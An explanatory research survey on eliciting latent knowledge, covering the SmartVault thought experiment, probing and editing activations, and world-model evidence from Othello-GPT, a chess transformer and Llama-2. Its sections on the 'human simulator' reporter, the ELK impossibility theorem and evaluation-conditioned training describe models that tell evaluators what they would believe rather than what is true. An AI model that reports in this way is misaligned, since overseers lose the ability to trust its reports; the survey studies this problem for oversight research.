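# Evidence for queryable internal world models in language models and game-playing agents

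## What it would mean to query a network's model of the world

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report the information it has about the world, including where people cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its standard statement in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety. Their example is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose internal weights are adjusted during training until its outputs score well. The network is trained only to predict what a camera will show, and the problem is how to get it to answer questions about things the camera does not show.

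Most networks in use are trained for tasks other than forecasting the world. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to continue text, and game-playing agents learn to choose moves. Neither has a part labelled as its forecast of the world, but either may contain a world model, meaning internal structure that tracks the state of an environment, predicts how it changes, or both. Researchers have looked for such structure for several years. The implications of their findings for ELK depend on whether the structure could serve as the forecasting network and be queried.

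### The diamond in the vault

The example from 2021 is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, which an AI system operates because nobody knows how to operate them well by hand. The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera's images so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the images the camera would show if the system carried out those actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

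But the video can look good even when the diamond is not safe. Some sequence of actions might let a thief put a screen in front of the lens with a picture of the diamond on it. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search would not reject the sequence. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a system that searches over complicated enough plans may find one that fakes the view from all of them.

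Christiano and colleagues argue that in such a case the predictor "knows" about the screen. It correctly forecast what the camera would show after the camera had stopped showing the room, and it could hardly have done so without some computation that depended on the screen. They offer informal criteria for knowledge, not a definition. The criteria include that the network's computation should have a feature that robustly correlates with the fact in question, and that this correlation should be causally responsible for the network's low loss (the error score that training reduces). The criteria matter because accurate forecasts alone don't establish that a predictor knows the cause of what it forecasts. If nearly every sequence of actions ends with a diamond on camera, a predictor can score well by always forecasting a diamond, without computing how it got there. Researchers have to examine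 a real network to find out whether it computes the cause or takes this shortcut.

The proposal adds a reporter to get at this knowledge. The reporter takes the predictor's internal state and a question in ordinary language, and returns an answer. Training it requires questions with known answers. People can supply these for easy cases, for instance by letting a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when the tampering is too clever for anyone to see.

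### Two reporters with the same score

At least two different reporters would perform perfectly in that training: a direct translator, which outputs what the predictor internally represents as true, and a human simulator, which outputs what a human observer would believe given the same observations.

The 2021 report illustrates the difference by supposing that both the predictor and the human reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and converts its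 coordinates into one of the human's values. The human simulator uses only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted rest of the video, and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the two reporters disagree in only one of these cases:

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
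| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the cases where they can tell what happened. In those cases the human conclusion is true, so a reporter that gives the truth and a human simulator, which gives what a person would conclude, get the same loss. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces them.

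Christiano and colleagues doubt that the direct translator is generally simpler than the human simulator, so a preference for simplicity in training may not favour it. The human simulator's complexity depends on the human's model of the world, which has a fixed size. The direct translator has to translate between that model and the predictor's, and the gap between the two may grow as predictors get larger and their concepts less familiar. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center paid out $274,000 in prizes for ideas on how to favour the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* groups the main types of proposal among the 197 submitted by the counterexamples they face. Several proposals exploited the fact that the human simulator needs only the observations, while the direct translator has to read intermediate results from which the predictor derives them. The counterexample is that a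 reporter can sometimes work out what a person will believe from fewer of those intermediate results than it would need to work out the truth.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the difficulty precise with a theorem about agents that answer questions about an environment. It calls an answer honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model. Suppose the evaluator who scores the answers is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, and the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training. The method may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent capable enough to learn them becomes such a simulator. When the evaluator makes no mistakes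 in training, the theorem shows only that this can happen, not how likely it is. The theorem also covers only methods that depend on the agent's behavior. It doesn't apply to methods that read or constrain the network's internals, which is a good reason to study those internals.

### What the vault takes for granted

The vault has a convenient design. Its predictor learns from prediction errors, so low error is at least some evidence of knowledge about whatever causes the images. The predictor is also separate from the search procedure that selects actions, so an engineer could replace the search or give it a different goal without changing the predictor. The predictor can forecast the results of actions that nobody will ever take, and a reporter can read its internal state.

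This is an old design, which *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, traces to an early system by Jürgen Schmidhuber. In that system, a controller had an additional module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The 2021 report treats the design as a convenience. It concedes in a footnote that a real predictor need not divide neatly into a stage that works out the situation and a stage that renders the video. In another footnote, it says that the problem carries over "almost verbatim" to agents that learn from reward alone, or to any system that has gained useful knowledge through training. The problem does carry over, but it's much less obvious that such systems contain anything that functions as the predictor. Judging what would count requires knowing how researchers look inside a network.

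### Reading and changing activations

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A reporter would read these activations.

Most language models, and some networks that play games, are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words, or moves) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own result to it, so information from an early layer stays available to later ones.

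A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. For example, a researcher might run a network that plays a board game on thousands of positions, record the activations and the contents of a certain square each time, and fit a weighted sum that predicts the contents from the activations. If the sum also works on new positions, the activations contain that information in an accessible form. In a well-known case, researchers read the board this way from Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves.

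When does a successful probe deserve to count as the discovery of a world model? Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a definition. Let α be the process that turns a state of the world w into an input, f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations, and g the probe. The activations contain a world model if

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

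holds to a good approximation, where φ is a simple description of the world, such as a diagram of the board, and g is simple as well. The demand for simplicity does most of the work. A powerful enough probe could reconstruct the board from a bare record of the moves, and its success would then be a fact about the probe. Li and colleagues add two checks for trivial cases. An equally simple function of the raw input must fail to do the job, which is harder to satisfy than it sounds: mere counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of some geography. The description must also not be simply recoverable from the output, since a network that has to label the sentiment of a text will obviously represent sentiment.

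A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases where a familiar human concept is a very complicated function of a network's internals, and in those cases a linear probe would find nothing even though the information was present.

A successful probe also doesn't establish that the network uses the information the probe reads. Li and colleagues give the example of a network whose activations are split into two blocks, with a perfect world model in one block and all later layers reading only the other. The probe would succeed even though the world model had no effect on the output. To rule this out, researchers perform an intervention, in which they change activations during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. In 2017, for example, researchers found a single unit that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict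 the next character of Amazon reviews. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. In a transformer, an intervention may have to change activations at several layers at once, because more than one layer can read and write the same information in the residual stream.

### Where things stand and what would follow

The phrase "world model" covers two things that ELK needs, and a network may have one without the other. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes them in the standard notation of decision theory and control. At time t, the environment is in state sₜ. The agent sees an observation oₜ, which may reveal only part of the state, and takes an action aₜ. A policy π(aₜ | hₜ) maps the history of observations and actions hₜ to what the agent does.

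A state estimate represents how things are now. In probabilistic form, it is p(sₜ | hₜ), the probability of each possible state given the history. A transition model represents what state follows from a given state and action, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). In chess, a photograph of the board gives the state and the rulebook gives the transitions, and neither can replace the other. In the vault, answering "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" requires a state estimate, while answering "Would it still be there if the rear door opened?" also requires a transition model. The definition from Li and colleagues covers only states, and they leave the effects of actions to future work.

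The textbook way to update a state estimate is to apply the transition model to the old estimate and the action just taken, then correct the result using the new observation. So a network that tracks a hidden state accurately probably does something equivalent to applying a transition model, at least for actions that have occurred. This is less than the vault's predictor provides, because its operators can also run it on actions that nobody has taken.

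A model-based agent has a predictive model of its environment, which its designers either supply or train, and typically uses it to try out actions in simulation. A model-free agent learns its policy directly from reward, or learns to estimate future reward, and has no component designed to predict the environment. Something like a model may still form inside it. Li and colleagues mention model-free navigation agents in which researchers found evidence of internal maps. Such a map would not establish that the agent also performs look-ahead, meaning internal computation about later moves that affects its choice of the present one, because an agent can use a map to choose a step without simulating the steps after it.

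### Why language models and game agents fit only in part

A language model learns by prediction, like the vault's predictor, but it predicts text written mostly by people. Estimating what a writer believes therefore directly helps lower its loss, sometimes more than estimating what is true. The human simulator becomes a danger in the vault when someone trains the reporter, but in a language model the predictor probably already contains much of the material for one. Christiano and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem, writing that as such models improve, it becomes harder to tell whether the words express the model's own beliefs or a forecast of what a human would say. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the old distinction to language models through the hypothesis that internal features track the truth while training shapes the outputs to suit what an evaluator can observe.

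A language model also lacks the vault's division between forecasting and acting. If one writes out an agent's task g, its observations and its actions as a single sequence of tokens, next-token prediction covers both, as Zhu shows with the chain rule of probability:

p(oₜ₊₁, aₜ | hₜ, g) = π(aₜ | hₜ, g) · p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, g)

The first factor on the right is a policy, and the second predicts the consequences of the action. One network can learn both with the same weights, and which one it computes depends on whether the next token belongs to an action or an observation. A person can type in an action and let the model continue with the result, but this queries the model through its outputs. The reason for wanting a reporter was that those outputs may follow what people would say.

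A game agent that learns only from reward differs more from the vault example, because its training never scores it on a forecast. Strong play is evidence that the network takes account of whatever matters to the choice of moves, but nothing in training pushes it to represent anything else. Zhu calls a representation "control sufficient" if an agent that acts on it can do as well as one with access to the full history, and such a representation can discard a great deal. Suppose an agent runs the vault and earns reward whenever a diamond appears on camera. Its training would not require it to distinguish the diamond from a good fake, and if the network never made that distinction, a reporter could not extract it.

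### Five tests

For evidence about such different systems, a common yardstick helps. The five tests that follow are this reference's own. They borrow from Li and colleagues, and from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), in which Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein ask when a structure inside a language model counts as a belief. Their requirements are accuracy, coherence, uniformity across domains, and use, and they hold that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. For a network that plays chess, the tests come down to these questions:

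1. Readable: can a simple probe tell from the activations which piece stands on a given square?
2. Used: if a researcher edits the activations so that the probe reports an empty square, does the network go on to play as if the square were empty?
3. Consistent: when two different orders of moves lead to the same position, does the network treat the results as the same position?
4. Separable from the policy: can a researcher run the part that represents the board without the part that picks moves, and learn what would follow from a move that the network would never play?
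5. Able to answer questions nobody labelled: can a reporter that learned only from questions about where pieces stand say correctly whether a bishop is free to move?

Researchers may be able to read a world model from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it, as in the example of the two blocks of activations. A network may also use a world model that isn't consistent. An intervention shows that a representation affects the output in the cases the researcher tried, but in other cases the network may rely on rules of thumb that contradict it. A language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan had no coherent street map. Its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets, Quanta Magazine reported in 2025.

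Consistency doesn't imply separability. A table listing the best move for every chess position treats identical positions identically, but it doesn't show what happens after a bad move. In classical control theory, by contrast, the optimal controller for a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs consists of a filter that estimates the state and a separate rule that multiplies the estimate by fixed gains. An engineer can disconnect the rule and still read the system's estimated state from the filter. Nobody designed such a separation into language models or model-free agents, so if one exists, it arose during training.

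A reporter might give honest answers about a network whose world model can't be separated from its search, since ELK requires only the answers. Separability matters mostly for questions about actions the policy would reject, which are the questions an overseer would want to ask before letting a system act. But even a fully separable model may not yield answers where there are no labels. The vault example stipulates that the predictor is readable, used, consistent and separate from the search, and a reporter trained on it could still be a human simulator.

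## Board positions inside networks trained on game moves

Board games suit this research because a short program can compute the true position from a list of moves, so researchers can check every probe output. The most closely studied case is a small transformer that learned to continue games of Othello.

### Othello and Othello-GPT

Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. On each turn, a player places a disc on an empty square. The move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in an unbroken line, along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. For example, if a black disc is followed by two white discs and then an empty square, Black can play on the empty square and flip both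 white discs. A player with no legal move passes.

An Othello position is hard to work out from a list of moves because discs flip. An occupied square stays occupied, but its disc may change colour many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on Othello games. It has 8 layers and about 25 million weights. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move written as one of 60 tokens, one for every square outside the centre four. Nothing in the tokens themselves shows which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4. The training data included no boards or rules, and the network's only task was to predict the next move. Because the moves are random, the best possible prediction gives every legal move equal probability.

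After training, the network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the tree of possible games, and trained another copy on the rest. This copy's error rate on games it could not have memorised was still only 0.02%. The network could reach this accuracy by tracking the board, or by learning a very large collection of regularities about which moves follow which.

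### Reading the board and editing it

To look for a board inside the network, the researchers trained probes at each layer to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. Slightly more powerful probes, with one hidden layer, were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the seventh layer, but on more than 25% in the random network. This difference suggests that the more powerful probes were not computing the position from a record of the moves, because a random network preserves some of that record and such probes should have done nearly as well there.

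Li and colleagues then edited the board that the probe had found. They fed in part of a game and took the activations x at the latest move, partway through the network. The probe p read a board B from these activations. They chose a board B′ that differed from B in a single square, with a white disc turned black, for instance, and adjusted the activations in small steps, each in the direction that brought the probe's answer closer to B′:

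x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here L is the error between the probe's output and B′, and α sets the step size. The network then continued its computation from the edited activations. In one example the next layer undid the change, so the researchers repeated the edit at every remaining layer.

If the network uses this representation, its predicted moves should now be the legal moves on B′, including any that are illegal in the actual game. Li and colleagues counted a square as predicted if its probability exceeded 1/(2N), half of an even share among the N legal moves on B′. They counted as errors the illegal squares that the network predicted and the legal squares that it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the unedited predictions averaged 2.23 errors when scored against B′, and the edit cut this to 0.22.

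In another 1,000 cases, B′ was a board that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 1.76 to 0.18. This result is stronger evidence, because a network that had only associated familiar sequences of moves with likely continuations would have no basis for predicting moves on such a board. Neither the network nor the probe had seen one in training. The representation seems to work as a board whose squares can vary one at a time, at least when researchers change one square and look only at the next move.

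The team also trained a version on about 140,000 games between human players trying to win. This version's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best non-linear probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares. To see which squares mattered to a prediction, the researchers edited each square in turn and measured the change in the predicted move's probability. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

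### From black and white to mine and yours

The failure of the linear probes was puzzling because each layer of a transformer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so information that the network uses should usually be available to a weighted sum. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the earlier probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. Othello-GPT represents a disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The network predicts moves for both sides under the same rules, so this coding lets it use the same computations on every turn.

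Take a black disc on C3 that stays black for two turns. In a simplified picture, the activations contain a number u for this square, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". When Black is about to move, the disc is Black's own and u = +1. Black plays somewhere else, and now White is about to move. Nothing has happened on C3, but u is now −1. A white disc on the same square would give the opposite values:

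| Disc on C3 | u when Black is to move | u when White is to move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +1 | −1 |
| White | −1 | +1 |

A linear probe for "black" computes wu + b, where u is +1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and it classifies the disc as black when the result is positive. For a black disc, correct classification requires w + b > 0 on Black's turn and −w + b > 0 on White's, and adding these gives b > 0. For a white disc, it requires −w + b < 0 and w + b < 0, which give b < 0, so no choice of w and b works for both colours. Adding a second input v, which is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, doesn't help because its term cancels in the same sums. The colour is the product of u and v, and a weighted sum can't multiply two of its inputs, though a small non-linear probe can approximate the product. A linear probe for "mine" works with w =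 1 and b = 0.

The failed probe's score fits this explanation. About 47% of squares in the test positions were empty, and empty squares are easy to identify because nobody has played on them. A probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 73% of the time. Nanda and colleagues measured 75% for black and white. A linear probe reached 99.6% when the labels were changed to mine, yours and empty.

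The recoding also made the edit much simpler. The linear probe has a direction in the activations for each state of each square, and the researchers just add the direction p_d for the state they want, scaled by a constant α, at each layer:

x′ = x + α p_d

Nanda and colleagues tested their edit on 1,000 cases in which they changed the owner of a disc. It left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 with no edit. The older method, which uses repeated gradient steps, left 0.12 on the same test. The 2022 paper had reported 0.22 for that method. The difference may be because the 2022 test used a threshold to decide which moves counted as predictions, while Nanda and colleagues counted the N most probable moves.

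A linear probe can therefore recover the board poorly or almost perfectly from the same network, depending on which labels people choose. "Mine" and "yours" are obvious categories for a two-player game in hindsight, but a network that models something less familiar might use categories that nobody has labels for.

### A network trained on chess transcripts

Othello-GPT learned from random games made by a program, and a second version, trained on human games, gave weaker results. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the second version had been trained on too few games. He trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The training data was 16 million games that people had played on the website Lichess.

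The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn, so it wasn't replaying memorized games. Karvonen trained linear probes to sort each square into one of 13 classes (empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour). He trained separate probes for White's and Black's turns, which avoids the problem with colours. The best probe was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% on a network with random weights.

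Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the network's activations, leaving the record of moves unchanged. If the edit worked, the network should choose moves that are legal on a board without that piece. In 5,000 positions, 92% of the edited network's moves were legal on that board, compared with about 41% for the unedited network, which often moved the piece missing from that board. The edit was less precise than in Othello. In the example Karvonen shows, deleting one pawn also blurred the network's representation of the other pawns.

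Human games, unlike random ones, involve players of different strength. The record the network reads does not include a player's strength, but knowing it helps to predict the next move. A linear probe on the trained network distinguished players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess skill) below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on a randomly initialized network reached 69.3%, so some of the signal is easy to pick up from the text, but training added a good deal.

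Karvonen also edited the network's estimate of player skill. He averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the activations as the network played. The alternative was to add a direction taken from the skill probe. In games from the normal starting position, adding the skill direction raised the larger network's win rate against Stockfish only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it cut the rate to 11.9%. When each game began with 20 random moves, adding it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

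He suggests that the random moves look like the work of weak players, so the network predicts the weak moves such players would make next. If so, the network could have chosen better moves, but its output reflected its estimate of the players' skill. This is a small, measurable case of the problem that makes ELK hard to apply to language models, where a network's output follows what people would probably write even though its activations support a better answer.

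### How much of the board the moves already reveal

A figure like 99.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a probe could do by easier means. The 2025 definition of a world model demands that an equally simple function of the raw input should fail, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turned a similar demand into a number in October 2026. His method compares a probe's accuracy A with a floor F, the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a restricted description of the input, and a ceiling C, the accuracy that the full input allows. The score is the share of the gap between them that the probe covers:

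U = (A − F) / (C − F)

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The floor depends on what the restricted description includes. If the classifier gets only the move number and the location of the square, it is right 62% of the time. Garg's richest description adds whether anyone has played on the square, which player did, and how long ago. This is the board as it would look if discs never flipped, and a classifier trained on it is right about 80% of the time. So the remaining 20 points are the part of the task that depends on working out the flips. Garg measured new probes on Othello-GPT against this floor:

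| Labels and probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of the gap covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, white, empty: linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty: non-linear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty: linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than a classifier that ignores flips, so its 74% accuracy is not evidence that the network represents the board. The probe for mine and theirs closes 92% of the gap, which supports the claim that the network computes flips. Garg also gave a linear classifier both the description of the moves and the activations. Adding the activations did not improve accuracy for black and white, but it raised accuracy for mine and theirs from 81% to 99%.

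The middle row probably understates what a non-linear probe can do, because Garg trained his probes on fewer positions than the original study used. The original study's 1.7% error would correspond to a share of about 0.91 above the same floor. Garg's audit doesn't cover chess, but the floor there is probably high too, because a chess record names the piece and the square it moves to. The edits are therefore stronger evidence that Karvonen's network represents the board than the probe's 99.6% accuracy.

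Garg points out that the floor also has a limit. A description that included rough rules for guessing the flips would predict more of the board, so the network would get less credit. Probes for positions can't settle whether the network itself does anything better than apply rough rules.

### Positions without a step-by-step update

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) describe a game of this kind by a starting board B₀, a rule V that gives the legal moves for any board, and a rule U that takes a board and a move and returns the next board. U is a transition model, while the boards that probes read are state estimates. Chawla and colleagues use "world model" only for a representation from which one can reconstruct the state, which they distinguish from a model that predicts forward.

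Othello-GPT must rebuild the board from the whole list of moves on every turn, whereas a person following a game would keep one board in mind and update it after every move. The network finishes its board only in the later layers, and information in a transformer never passes from a later layer to an earlier one, so the early layers that start building the new board have no access to the finished old one. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move would take about as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60, and the network has 8.

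A researcher can find out what would follow from a move by adding it to the list of moves and reading the resulting board with a probe. But the network seems to have no component that takes an arbitrary board and a move and returns the next board, which is what someone looking for the vault's predictor would hope to find. The edits changed the network's predictions for one turn, but they don't show whether an edited board would carry over correctly to later turns.

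The network represents some of the changes a move makes to the board. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify which discs the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. Measured against the board with that disc unflipped, errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The edit was less effective than directly editing the network's representation of the board.

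They also found that the network doesn't always need its internal board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often computes the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its board is completely right. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal, so a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the board still changed the predictions in this phase, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edits. The network apparently combines more than one method of predicting legal moves.

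### Many small rules

In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons (single units within a layer) concluded that Othello-GPT probably gets the flips right in so few layers by using a "bag of heuristics", a large number of independent local rules that are each right most of the time. One neuron in an early layer implements roughly this rule: if the latest move was on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The neuron doesn't check who owns the discs, so it sometimes fires when it should not, and later layers correct the mistake. It doesn't apply the same rule elsewhere on the board. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains one compact procedure.

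Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched automatically for rules that describe when neurons activate. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next one along a diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own disc, which makes a move on the empty square legal.

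To test whether these neurons matter, the researchers switched off the ones whose rules matched a chosen pattern. They compared positions where that pattern made a square legal with positions where a different pattern did. With the central 16 squares excluded, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions in the first group and 0.76% in the second. This tenfold difference supports the trees' rules. But in more than nine out of ten positions in the first group, the move kept at least 1% of its probability, so other parts of the network must support the same prediction. Singh and colleagues suggest that the neurons their trees could not describe take part in more distributed computations. They cite separate work on circuits that carry changes of ownership across turns and don't fit the pattern of local rules.

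Heuristics can amount to knowledge of the rules, because a complete and correct set of local checks is the rule written out case by case. An ordinary program that lists the legal moves also performs a long series of local checks, and if it ran them all at once, they would look much like these neurons. If the network's set is incomplete, or some of its checks are only usually right, the network will fail in unusual positions that the general rule would handle. The rule may also be harder for a reporter to find than the board. The network's board has a direction for each square that a probe can read, but its version of the flipping rule is scattered over many neurons, and researchers have not yet found a single place where a reporter could look to learn it.

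### Two rulebooks in one network

Chawla and colleagues studied the rules by training transformers of the same design on mixtures of two games with different rules. They used 20 million random games of each and did not label which game a sequence came from. In a variant called NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs.

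The networks trained on a mixture of two games used much the same internal board for both. The probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the mixture with NoMidFlip and about 0.67 in the mixture with DelFlank (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Even so, when the researchers edited the board in one game using directions from a probe trained on the other, the predicted moves changed almost as accurately as with the matching probe. The direction for "this disc is mine" therefore seems largely independent of the game's rules.

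A third variant, Iago, kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the tokens, so that each token stood for a different square. The probe directions for Othello and Iago initially had a similarity of about 0.03. After a single rotation of the whole activation space, their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. So the network had learned the same arrangement of squares under both vocabularies.

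Some openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards. For standard Othello and NoMidFlip, the researchers traced the network's handling of these openings to a small circuit. A block of neurons in layer 4 produces a signal on the squares where the two sets of rules give different results, and one attention head in layer 5 (a component that moves information between tokens) passes it on. Before any steering, 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one of the two games went to standard Othello moves. Steering the circuit in one direction raised this share to 68%, and steering it in the other cut it to 1%.

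When the researchers steered layer 5 alone with a direction for which game is being played, the predicted moves shifted towards NoMidFlip, but the NoMidFlip board that probes read from later layers hardly changed. In such a case, someone relying on the board probe would miss the change that altered the network's predictions.

The results for DelFlank were different. Sequences that fit both standard Othello and DelFlank are extremely rare among random DelFlank games. Out of 20 million, the researchers expect about 19 to still be ambiguous at move 10. On longer sequences of this kind, the probe for the standard board was about 99% accurate at layer 5, while the probe for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate. In effect, the network kept tracking the standard board while its representation of the DelFlank board degraded. Steering the network at layer 2 raised accuracy on the DelFlank board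 to only 77%. An overseer could not have reliably read the board state under the less likely rules from this network, even though the sequence was legal under them.

### Noticing an illegal move

A network that represents the rules might also register when a move breaks them. In November 2026, Cao, Hindupur and Ba tested this in *From States to Dynamics* with three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move legal only for the other player.

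The researchers first measured how often Othello-GPT makes illegal moves. They let it generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, and used those predictions to calculate the chance that a game would contain an illegal move by a given point. This chance reached 7.1% by the end of the game. The main text of the study presents the figure as the probability of an illegal next move, but the appendix shows that it accumulates over the game. It is also averaged only over games that were still legal at that point. Of the games the network produced, 11.5% contained an illegal move, because a very small error rate per move adds up over a whole game. This network is also the favourable case, since the version trained on human games does not even treat identical boards alike.

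To test detection, Cao and colleagues took legal games and replaced one move with an illegal one. A linear probe trained on labelled examples distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

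They also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations at layer 5 move from one turn to the next and compares this with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game. A move gets a high score if the activations change less, relative to that usual distance, in the four steps starting at that move than in the four steps before it. The detector reached an AUROC of about 0.68. It did best on moves that trapped no pieces (0.76) and was not much better than guessing on moves to occupied squares (0.60).

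The researchers then applied the same measure to the output of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The best of eight designs raised the AUROC to about 0.75, though the true improvement may be a little smaller because they selected that design by its performance on this task.

The gap between 0.94 and these figures matters for ELK because people who can't tell a violation from a legal move would need a detector that works without labels. The activations clearly contain information about legality, and labelled examples are enough to extract most of it, but detection without labels is weak. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the detector working directly on the activations caught 66% of the illegal moves and flagged 32% of the legal ones. In games where nearly every move is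 legal, almost all the moves it flagged would be legal.

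## Places, dates, situations and upcoming words inside language models

There is no program to compute the true state of what ordinary text describes, as there is for a board game. Researchers looking for world models in language models therefore mostly rely on facts they can look up, such as a city's location, or on short texts they write themselves.

### Maps and calendars

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map inside Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 or 70 billion weights. They compiled three lists of places, with about 39,600 around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 19,800 in New York City. They also compiled three lists of dated items: 37,500 historical figures with their years of death, 31,300 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,400 *New York Times* headlines.

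They ran each name through a model and recorded the activations at its last token. If A is the table of activations, with one row per name, and Y the table of true coordinates or dates, the linear probe is the set of weights W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the probe's predictions. The second penalises large weights, which limits how much the probe can memorise. Gurnee and Tegmark then tested the probe on names it had not seen. Their measure, R², is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. These are the results for linear probes a little past the middle of each model:

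| Names | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| US places | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Headlines | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The fit improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Non-linear probes did little better than linear ones. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the fit clearly worse.

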